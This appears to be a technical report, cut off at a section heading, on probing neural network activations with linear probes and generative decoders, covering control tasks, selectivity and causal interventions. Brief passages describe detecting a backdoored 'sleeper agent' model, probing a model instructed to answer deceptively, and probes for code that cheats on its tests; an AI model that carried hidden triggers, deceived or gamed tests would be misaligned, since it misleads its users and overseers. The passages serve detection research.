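# Probing neural representations: simple probes on continuous activations and probes with generative decoders

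## What probes measure and why an added decoder complicates the answer

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property from another neural network's internal state, which is a long list of numbers that nobody can interpret by eye. The property might be a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a film review or the truth of a statement. The idea came from neuroscience, where researchers were already training classifiers on brain activity in the early 2000s (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). Some recent probes are language models that answer questions about the internal state in sentences. These answers are far more detailed than a classifier's label, but it is much harder to tell where they come from.

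The network under study is the encoder. It processes its input in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The list of numbers at one layer is called an activation, or a vector. Most current language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate activation for every token at every layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe these activations as a running sum, in which each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The activation at layer 20 is therefore the token's initial representation plus everything the first 20 layers added. A typical model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A text of 100 tokens yields 3,200 vectors, and researchers have to choose which of them to probe.

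To train a probe, researchers label a set of inputs with the property of interest, run the encoder on each one, and save the activation at a chosen layer and position. They then fit a small model to predict the label from the saved activation and score it on inputs held out from the fitting. The encoder's parameters stay frozen throughout, because otherwise the encoder could learn the property during the experiment and the score would no longer describe the original network. Even with a frozen encoder, the score also depends on the probe, the examples used to fit it, and the encoder's training data (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*).

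### The linear classifier probes of 2016

Researchers had fitted classifiers to word vectors by 2015, but the usual starting point for probing layer by layer is the work of Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They studied image classifiers. At each layer $k$, with activation $h_k$, they fitted

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

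where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the only things the probe learns. Each class gets a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and the softmax turns those sums into probabilities. The labels were the same classes that the network itself was learning to predict. Alain and Bengio compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error fell at almost every step from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer probed. Some of that fall comes from pooling each channel into a single number to keep the probes small, which leaves three numbers per picture at the input and 2,048 at the deepest layer. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six successive layers that all had 1,024 channels, so the deeper activations really were easier to classify.

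A layer receives only the previous layer's output, so it cannot add information about the picture. This is the data processing inequality: if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. A linear probe can still do better at deeper layers because its accuracy depends on the form of the information, which improves with depth. Alain and Bengio illustrated the importance of form by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person can recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

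A probe can also score well on an encoder that has learned nothing. In their test on a small network for handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers while the weights were still random.

### From a weighted sum to an image generator

Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use probes with several layers, partly because a linear probe, unlike a deeper one, has a single best fit. Others have used far more complex probes. The options below are listed roughly in order of capacity, meaning the range of functions the readout can learn.

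- A linear probe with a yes/no answer has 4,097 adjustable numbers on an activation of size 4,096.
- A small multilayer network puts a nonlinear layer in between. With 256 units there it has about a million adjustable numbers, and it can combine coordinates in ways that a weighted sum cannot.
- Attention pooling takes the activations at all positions, learns how much weight to give each and classifies the weighted average. It can have few parameters, but it can find the one position in a long text that matters.
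- A fine-tuned language model takes activations in place of some of its input tokens and produces text. It has billions of parameters.
- An image generator takes activations and produces a picture.

The biggest step in this list is from attention pooling to the language model, which differs in prior training as well as size. The smaller readouts usually start from scratch, so they learn whatever they contribute from the probing examples. Generative decoders can also use what they learned before probing: a language model was trained on a large part of the public internet, and an image generator has learned what pictures tend to look like.

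Ivanova and colleagues note that nearly every probe of an artificial network maps activations to features, which is what decoding means in neuroscience. In that broad sense, all the probes in this report are decoders. This report uses "generative decoder" more narrowly, for a trainable component that takes activations as input and produces text or an image. One that produces text is also called a verbalizer.

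### Four claims behind one score

Suppose a probe reads some property with 95% accuracy. People have taken scores like that to support at least four different claims:

1. The information is present in the activation.
2. The information is easy to extract.
3. The encoder uses the information to produce its output.
4. The encoder computed the information, and did not merely copy it from the input.

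The weakest claim a probe can support is that information is present in an activation, and this claim is nearly trivial when the probe is powerful. If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently powerful probe can extract from the activation anything it could extract from the input. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A good enough decoder could identify objects from the signals in the eye, but that would not show that the eye recognises objects.

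A probe's failure is also weak evidence that information is absent. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) wrote ten versions of each of a set of arithmetic word problems, identical except for one digit. Any difference between the ten activations at the end of the prompt must therefore come from that digit. When the average of the ten was subtracted from each activation, a probe read the digit with a mean accuracy per model of 0.79 to 0.97 across four language models, where chance is 0.10. A standard probe, which gets one prompt at a time, reached only 0.12 to 0.27, even though the activations contained information about the digit.

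Simple probes are good at measuring how easily information can be extracted from activations, but the result depends on how the researcher defines the labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes scored only 62–75% at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but reached 99% on the same network and board when the labels were "mine" and "yours". Scores from high-capacity probes are also harder to interpret, because a flexible probe may do the extracting work itself. There are formal measures of how much the probe contributes to a score.

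Whether the encoder uses the information is a causal question, so answering it requires changing the activation and observing the output. Merin did this with prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", in which the model has to work out the unnamed country. From layer 12 on, a probe at the last token read the country with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00, yet replacing the entire activation there with one from another prompt did not change the answer. Elsewhere in the prompt, swapping only the part of the activation that encodes the country changed the answer 79 percentage points more often than a random swap did. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, middle-layer activations influence the count although a linear probe reads it from them only weakly. A probe reads the count well from the final-layer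 activations, but changing those has no effect on the model's count. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), deleting features that only the probe relied on disrupted the probe's reading but did not change the model's behaviour.

The remaining possibility is that the probe does some of the computation itself. An activation late in a text contains information about much of the earlier text. In Merin's experiments, even a colour word in an irrelevant added sentence could be read from the activation at the end of the prompt, with near-perfect accuracy under the same subtraction method. So a probe that seems to read a sum may be reading the two numbers and adding them. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises this possibility about its own results. Its probes recovered the correct answer more than 90% of the time, and the operands were almost perfectly readable at an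 early layer. The paper favours the view that the probes refine a partial result already in the activation, but it presents the alternative as a serious possibility.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) makes a more convincing case for computation. A small language model had to judge validity from a set of premises, and it answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, half of them wrongly. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid cases with a score of 0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple methods that used only the text reached at most 0.759. The probe's signal was weak in the early layers and grew through the middle ones. A simple probe is unlikely to do the logic itself, so these results suggest that the model did it. The same assumption can't be made about a verbalizer, because a strong language model could presumably judge validity from the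 same text.

Not every project needs all four claims. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in its prompt. The detector separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly. An alarm like this only requires that the information be present in a readable form and that the detector still work on new inputs. Explaining how the encoder works requires more than that.

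### Three sources for one answer

In an invented example, an encoder processes the sentence "Laura Whitcomb signed the contract on Tuesday." A researcher passes the activations to a language model that serves as the decoder and asks which country the person in the text comes from. The decoder correctly answers "the United States", though the sentence mentions no country. This doesn't establish that the activations encode Whitcomb's country of origin, because the decoder could have inferred it from her name.

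Whitcomb may have appeared in the encoder's training data, and the encoder's layers may have added her country to the activation when they processed her name.

But the activation also encodes the name. The decoder may recover "Laura Whitcomb" from the vector and produce the answer itself, either from its own facts about her or because the name sounds American. Recovering the input text from the activations and answering from that text is called text inversion. In that case, the activation supplied only text that the researcher already had.

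Or the activation may have contributed nothing. If most of the people in the decoder's training examples were American, "the United States" is the best guess for anyone, and the decoder would give the same answer if it were given a vector of random noise.

All of these mechanisms produce the same correct answer, so a test set of people with names like Whitcomb would give a high score whichever one was at work. A researcher can distinguish them only by changing something, such as the name or the encoder's training data. If the question is about a Kenji Morita, a decoder that relies on the most common answer still produces "the United States", while one that guesses the country from the name switches to "Japan". If the researcher retrains the encoder on articles in which Whitcomb is Chilean and leaves the decoder unchanged, the answer changes to "Chile" only if it comes from the encoder's knowledge.

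In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained encoders on biographies of invented people and asked a verbalizer for each person's country. It was right 72% of the time when the countries fitted the names. When they shuffled the countries and trained an encoder on the shuffled facts, accuracy dropped to 3%. The activations may never have held the shuffled countries in readable form, but even so, most of the 72% must have come from associations with the names. Li and colleagues want a verbalizer to convey privileged information, which a researcher can get from the encoder's internals but not from its input or by prompting the encoder.

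Simple probes have the same problem to a lesser degree. One of Merin's standard probes scored 40.8%, exactly the score it would have got by always choosing the most common digit. A linear probe trained on people and their countries could learn that certain kinds of name go with certain countries. But it cannot look up Laura Whitcomb, because its 4,097 parameters were fitted to other people's activations and contain no facts about her.

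### What each kind of probe offers

A simple probe tests for one property, which the researcher has to choose in advance and have labelled examples of. Belinkov considers this a limitation because researchers end up probing for whatever they have labels for or already expect to matter. If the encoder represents something that nobody thought to label, a simple probe will not detect it. However, a simple probe takes little compute, anyone can check its numerical output against the labels, and that output has few possible sources.

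A generative decoder accepts open questions, including ones that nobody posed during its training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on about a million examples to answer questions about activations. The researchers could then ask for a secret word that another model had learned to hint at but never state, a task where a fixed set of labels would have been little use. But such decoders also introduce the ambiguity of the Whitcomb example, which is hard to avoid when the decoder receives the question together with the activation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes these decoders as entangling reading out with answering, which makes it difficult to separate what the encoder represented from what the decoder already knew. The wording of an answer doesn't show whether it is reliable either, since Karvonen and colleagues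 acknowledge that their oracles frequently guess wrong and were not trained to express doubt.

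## Fitting a simple probe to continuous activations

Researchers do most of the work of building a simple probe before fitting it, when they decide what to claim, which examples to label and which activations to read.

### The claim and the labelled data

The first step is to write down the claim. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data set. "Language models represent truth" specifies almost none of these. A testable version would be that in layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B, at the full stop that ends a sentence, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates separates true from false statements about which country a city is in.

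The next step is to collect labelled examples in which as little as possible varies along with the property. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a template to write statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The correlation between these statements' truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them was 0.85, so a probe trained only on them might detect likely text rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore added negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in France"), for which the correlation was −0.63, and a set of nonfactual texts with likely or unlikely endings.

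Exposing a shortcut like this requires testing on a different kind of data, because the shortcut works equally well on both parts of a random split of one data set. *Latent Undertow* (2026) measures the drop in performance on a benchmark of 29 data sets by training probes on 28 and testing them on the one left out. The best mean AUROC on left-out sets containing both classes was 0.918, against 0.998 on data like the training data. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

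Positive examples are sometimes scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam using one to ten spam emails. Using all 1,750 legitimate emails, instead of only as many as there were spam emails, raised AUROC by 0.045 on average for the five best probes. They weighted the classes equally in the linear probes' loss and kept the test set balanced. When they tested the probes on text messages instead of emails, the gain was only 0.012, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell slightly.

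### Layer, position and pooling

To find out which layers and tokens to probe, Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt ending in a true statement about Toronto and saved the activations. They then replaced "Toronto" with "Chicago", which made the statement false, and ran the model again, swapping in the saved activations one at a time. The model's answer moved towards "TRUE" when they swapped activations over the city name, over the end of the statement and its punctuation, or at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. They probed the punctuation because activations over the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself. For example, all statements ending in "China" clustered together, whether true or false.

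When the relevant position varies from text to text, the probe has to pool over tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the common ways to do this. Here, $h_s$ is the activation at token $s$ of $S$, and $w$ holds the probe's weights.

| Pooling | Score | Behaviour on long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{S}\sum_s w^\top h_s$ | Dilutes a signal that appears in only a few tokens |
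| Maximum | $\max_s w^\top h_s$ | Catches a brief signal, but one stray token can raise a false alarm |
| Last token | $w^\top h_S$ | Works only if the encoder carries the information to the end |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest mean score over $T$ consecutive tokens | Catches a short passage and damps single-token spikes |

Researchers usually pick the layer by cross-validation on the training data. They split the data into five parts, fit the probe on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring. Versions of the same sentence or program should stay in the same part, or the probe will be scored on near-copies of what it was fitted to. The chosen layer's score is too optimistic, because picking the highest of 32 or 80 noisy scores favors layers that scored well by chance. *PRISM* (2026) therefore selects layers on validation data and leaves the final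 test set untouched. However, its validation set for one model gave little basis for choosing a layer, because it contained only two unsafe responses, both from the same family of scenarios.

### Fitting the direction

The usual methods all produce a weight vector $w$, also called the probe's direction. For yes/no labels $y_i \in \{0,1\}$, logistic regression models the probability of "yes" as

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

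and chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. Activations often have more coordinates than there are examples, so without a penalty the probe can fit the training labels perfectly in many different ways.

For a numerical label, such as a year of birth, ridge regression minimises

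$$\sum_i (w^\top h_i + b - y_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain what the penalty does by looking at one principal direction at a time. These are perpendicular axes along which the activations vary without correlation. With $n$ examples, the weight along such a direction $v$ is

$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(v, y)}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

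where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the activations along $v$. Suppose that a direction has variance 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.001 with the label. With $\lambda = 0$ its weight is 10. A direction with variance 1 and a real covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of only 0.5. Setting $\lambda/n = 0.1$ cuts the chance weight to 0.01 and the real one only to 0.45.

The difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. Its direction is

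$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-,$$

the mean activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected version, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. It gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model produces four activations with two coordinates each. Two come from true statements, $(3,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$, and two from false ones, $(1,2)$ and $(-3,-2)$. In each pair, the first statement is about cities and the second is about animals. Making a false statement true adds 2 to the first coordinate, and changing the topic from animals to cities adds 4 to both coordinates.

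The class means are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so the difference of means is $(2,0)$. It gives the true statements scores of 6 and −2 and the false ones scores of 2 and −6. A threshold at zero misclassifies half of the statements, because topic changes the first coordinate more than truth does.

Now fit least squares, which is ridge regression with $\lambda = 0$, to labels of $+1$ and $-1$. The data are symmetric around zero, so $b = 0$, and the best weights solve

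$$20w_1 + 16w_2 = 4, \qquad 16w_1 + 16w_2 = 0.$$

The solution is $w = (1,-1)$. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the topic and gives scores of exactly 1, 1, −1 and −1. On separable data, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the direction with the widest gap between the classes, which here is the same direction as $w$.

A ridge penalty adds $\lambda$ to both diagonal entries, 20 and 16. With $\lambda = 4$, the weights are about $(0.36, -0.29)$ and all four answers are still right. With $\lambda = 48$, the weights are about $(0.063, -0.016)$ and two answers are wrong. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches that of the difference of means.

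The direction $(1,-1)$ is better than $(2,0)$ for reading truth but worse for changing it. Adding $(2,0)$ to the false statement at $(1,2)$ gives $(3,2)$, the true statement on the same topic. Adding $(1,-1)$ instead gives $(2,1)$, which the probe also scores as true but which lies part of the way towards the other topic. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the reading direction a "filter" and the direction in which activations move a "pattern".

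The example also shows why a probe should read the continuous values. If an encoding keeps only the sign of each coordinate, $(3,2)$ and $(1,2)$ both become $(+,+)$, and a true statement looks the same as a false one. A description in words also loses the difference unless it reports the magnitudes. Even an encoding that keeps magnitudes can lose the signal. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Decodability is Not Causality* applied one to the activations used by a probe for code that cheats on its tests, and the rebuilt activations kept only 26% of the probe's margin.

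On real data, the best method depends on the test. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), the covariance-corrected probe beat the plain difference of means by 0.117 in AUROC on 22 hard cases but by only 0.002 on 54 easy ones. But in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), difference-of-means probes beat logistic regression by 0.070 on average when both were trained on textbook prose and tested on clinical notes in telegraphic shorthand. This is plausible given the example, where the weights $(1,-1)$ cancel the topic only if it moves both coordinates equally.

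### Threshold and test

A probe used as an alarm needs a threshold, although computing its AUROC does not require one. The threshold should come from validation data, for instance the score that only 1% of the negative validation examples exceed. The researcher then keeps that threshold unchanged and tests the probe once on held-out data of the same kind and once on the set that differs in kind. Adjusting the threshold on the new data would hide a failure that users would encounter, since they will rarely have labels for a new domain.

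It also helps to compare the probe with asking the model directly. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), probes on five models identified insecure code with an accuracy of 0.72–0.77 at a threshold of 0.5, while the same models' yes/no answers were near chance, at 0.49–0.52.

### Linear decodability without a linear representation

A probe that passes these tests shows that the property is linearly decodable, meaning that some weighted sum predicts it on new inputs. People often conclude that the encoder organises its activations around the property, which is a much stronger claim. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, separate the two. They write the activation for an input $x$ as

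$$f(x) = Wz(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $z$ holds the factors of interest, such as the positions of objects in a picture, $\mu$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is everything in the activation that is uncorrelated with them. In what they call a linear world model, most of the variance is in $Wz$, and the activations lie close to a flat sheet whose axes are the factors. In a kernel machine, a linear probe can read the factors just as accurately, but most of the variance is in $\varepsilon$ and the sheet is curved.

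The second case arises easily when activations are high-dimensional. A weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. In a simulation with two factors, forward $R^2$, the share of the factors' variance that the probe predicts, was nearly 1 for an untrained network with a width of about 100.

Real encoders of ordinary width are not quite in that regime. Kutluozen and colleagues read 12 positions in drawn scenes of people and animals from the activations of DINOv3-B/16, an image encoder with 768 numbers per activation. The trained encoder reached 0.91 and a randomly initialised copy 0.66. With one fixed ridge penalty for both, the copy seemed to reach only 0.33, because random features vary much less and the same penalty shrinks their contribution more. An untrained baseline therefore needs its own penalty, or the comparison will overstate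 how much training added.

Their diagnostics look at the activations as well as the probe:

- Reverse predictivity is the share of the activations' variance that a linear map from the factors can predict. If two coordinates hold the factors and 98 others hold unrelated values of equal variance, forward $R^2$ is 1 but reverse $R^2$ is 0.02.
- Spectral concentration measures how far the encoder's leading directions of variance are linear functions of the factors.
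- Transfer tests whether a probe fitted in one condition, here one drawing style, still works in another.

Reverse predictivity also has a ceiling, because $r$ independent factors cannot explain more variance than the $r$ largest principal components do. Dividing the score by this ceiling allows comparisons between encoders.

In the simulation at a width of 1,024, networks trained with and without a weight penalty both had a forward $R^2$ of 1.000, but their reverse $R^2$ was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without it. Untrained networks had a reverse $R^2$ of about 0.2. Probes can therefore perform equally well on quite different representations.

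On the drawn scenes, the trained DINOv3-B/16 had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.188 (31% of its ceiling), compared with 0.023 (4%) for the random copy. Spectral concentration was 0.26 for the trained model and 0.03 for the random copy. When the probe was applied to the other drawing style, its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.46, compared with 0.10 for the random copy. All six pretrained transformers had a higher reverse $R^2$ than their random copies. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model, forward $R^2$ rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while reverse $R^2$ fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The probe predicted positions more accurately from the larger model's activations, even though the positions accounted for less of their variance.

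Across all the data sets, the factors reached at most 0.53 of the maximum possible for any linear image of them. DINOv3-B/16 achieved this score on MPI3D-realistic, a benchmark of images with known factors, where random copies of the encoder averaged 0.42. On photographs of faces, trained encoders scored 0.28–0.36 and random ones 0.07–0.11. On some simple benchmarks, random encoders scored higher than trained ones, so a high score does not prove learning. This is probably because a few factors explain most of the pixels in such images, so an encoder that barely transforms its input does well.

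These low scores suggest that the probed factors are not the main axes of the representation. There may well still be a usable direction for each factor, because a general-purpose encoder has many things to represent and no single factor needs to account for much of the variance.

### Information that a linear probe misses

A linear probe can also fail because of the form of the label. Hue is circular, so a linear probe trained on values from 0 to 1 makes errors where 1 wraps back to 0. Predicting the sine and cosine of the hue angle avoids this. Lee and colleagues list days of the week and months of the year as circular in some language models.

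Superposition is harder to fix. It occurs when an encoder represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Suppose three concepts have the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, and only one is active at a time. No linear probe can give the third a positive score and the other two negative scores, because the third lies halfway between them and its score is always the average of theirs. A nonlinear rule that checks whether both coordinates are above zero detects the third concept every time.

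Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that recovering a million concepts, with 100 active at once, takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical transformer has 4,096. These figures only indicate the scale, because the formulas behind them leave out constant factors. They also apply to recovering all the concepts at once, and a probe for a single prominent concept may work well. Still, because of superposition, a linear probe that is perfect on its training distribution can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, which is another reason to use a test set that differs in kind from the training data.

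Subject-verb agreement has a different kind of nonlinear structure, because it depends on whether the two words match in number. No weighted sum of the two grammatical numbers can express a match, but their product can. Lee and Kondor (2026) tested this on three small language models in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Linear probes had AUROCs of 0.73–0.76, and probes that multiplied two weighted sums had AUROCs of 0.90–0.96. However, the subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the language model had never processed them together. The probe made the comparison itself, so the scores show only that grammatical number can be read from the activations at each word.

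Structural probes use a quadratic form to read a whole sentence's grammar. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) follows the standard recipe, which defines a distance between words $u$ and $v$ as

$$d(u,v) = \lVert B(h_u - h_v) \rVert^2.$$

Training fits the matrix $B$ so that this distance matches the number of steps between the two words in the sentence's grammatical tree. Such probes can find structure that a weighted sum misses, but probes that can compute more also have a greater need for checks such as control tasks, which measure what a probe can learn by itself. A good probe score is also weak evidence about the model's behaviour. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), the accuracy of syntax probes did not predict how well language models did on grammar tests.

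### Decodability and causal use

*Decodability is Not Causality* directly tests whether the features a probe weights most are the ones that drive the model's output. The encoder, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, was instructed to answer deceptively when judging statements as true or false. A truth probe at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. A sparse autoencoder then split the activations at that layer into 16,384 features, each with a direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$.

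The study ranked these features in two ways. The probe ranking used $|w^\top d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature's direction lines up with the probe. The output ranking used the average size of the gradient $\partial M/\partial f_i$, where $M$ is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though this is far more than the 0.61 expected by chance.

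The intervention subtracted the chosen features from the activation,

$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i,$$

and let the model finish its computation. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and random features 1%. The probe-only features shifted the probe's own reading far more than the shared ones did, by 0.24 against 0.05 in relative terms. On held-out statements the difference in flips was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

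Removing the probe's direction entirely flipped 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction did affect its answers. Ranking features by the weights alone was misleading because it ignores how strongly each feature fires. A set of 16 features chosen with strength taken into account flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features best aligned with the probe. The flips did not make the model more honest. In one run of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results all come from one model and one layer.

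The fitting method can determine whether an intervention works. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for birth year in Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had shown that this model has a direction that controls the years it gives. They took the activation for one person, replaced its component along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade moved to match. The unpenalised probe fitted the birth years best, with a squared error of 0.067 against 0.251 for a ridge probe. But intervening along its direction left an error of 13.7 in the predicted decade, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe reduced this to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction optimised for the intervention. They chose the ridge penalty by its intervention error on the same data, so the 7.1 is probably slightly too low.

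A successful intervention along a direction is evidence that the encoder uses the information there, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the probe may have found the wrong direction. This happened with the unpenalised probe, and someone who had tried only that probe would have wrongly concluded that Llama-2-7B does not use the birth year in its activations.

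## Measuring how much the probe itself contributes

A high probe score can mean that the encoder has arranged its activations so that the property is easy to read, or that the probe learned the labels from something else in the activations, such as the identity of the word. To tell which, researchers change the labels or the encoder, fit the same probe again and compare the scores.

### Control tasks and selectivity

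In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) made a control task by replacing the labels of a real task with random ones. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns one of 45 tags to each word of a text. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags drawn more often, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If the tag drawn for "dog" was "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test data was labeled an adverb.

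Nothing about language predicts these tags. A probe can get them right only by working out which word an activation belongs to and remembering the tag for that word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model that has a layer of context-free word vectors and two recurrent layers above it. On the first recurrent layer, the results in percent were:

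| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also learned nearly all the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech, because the probe could have scored about as well by memorising each word's usual tag. Its low selectivity doesn't prove that it did. Even the linear probe, with about 46,000 weights, learned 71% of the random tags.

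Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the control. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help. With a dropout rate of 0.4, the 1,000-unit probe had a selectivity of 4.1.

Selectivity alone is a poor guide to choosing a probe, because some properties need a larger one. In another task, the probe predicted which word each word depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single weight matrix, reached 89.0% accuracy, and a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3%. The larger probe had a selectivity of −0.7, because it learned the random version of the task even better. Hewitt and Liang still concluded that ELMo contains some information about sentence structure that the bilinear probe cannot extract.

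A control task also has to match the shortcut the probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they must have used information besides position.

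### Untrained encoders and shuffled labels

To measure how much of the score depends on the encoder's training, which a control task doesn't show, researchers keep the real labels and replace the encoder with a copy whose weights are random. If the probe does equally well on the copy, the input and the architecture are enough to explain the score.

Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but ran them through an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly from the untrained network, compared with 97.2% from ELMo's first recurrent layer and 96.6% from its second. Training the recurrent layers added less than a percentage point of accuracy. But selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising words.

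The two kinds of control can give opposite verdicts. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, used the language model GPT-2 as its own probe. They froze its weights and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors placed before the text, so that GPT-2 itself would output the tag. They compared this with two ordinary probes on GPT-2's activations (in percent):

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 |
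|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with a trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| Multilayer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

The prefix contributes the most when measured by selectivity but the least when measured by the random-encoder test, because on random weights it barely beats always choosing the most common tag, which gives 12.6%. Control accuracy also fell on the random model, for instance from 69.6% to 45.7% for the multilayer probe. Li and colleagues concluded that control accuracy depends on the encoder as well as the probe. An encoder that makes words easy to identify makes random tags easier to learn.

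They preferred the result of the random-encoder test, but it is hard to interpret for the prefix because GPT-2 is both encoder and probe. Randomising its weights destroys the probe too, so the 13.1% doesn't show how much the intact pretrained network contributes.

Shuffling the labels without keeping them consistent for each word can reveal whether information has leaked from the training set to the test set. A probe may memorise the shuffled labels, but this won't help it on new examples, so its test score should fall to chance. If it doesn't, there is probably a leak. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole label sequences between inputs, which preserved any link between a label and its position. On a task that tracked whether a count was odd or even, the control probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, against a baseline of 0.5, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

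Shuffled labels can also serve as a control for interventions. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) moved activations along the directions of probes for concepts such as intention to see whether a model's judgments of blame changed. As controls, they applied changes of the same size along a random direction and along the direction of a probe fitted to shuffled labels. Any effect that the controls also produce comes from disturbing the model rather than from the concept.

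### The argument for using the best probe

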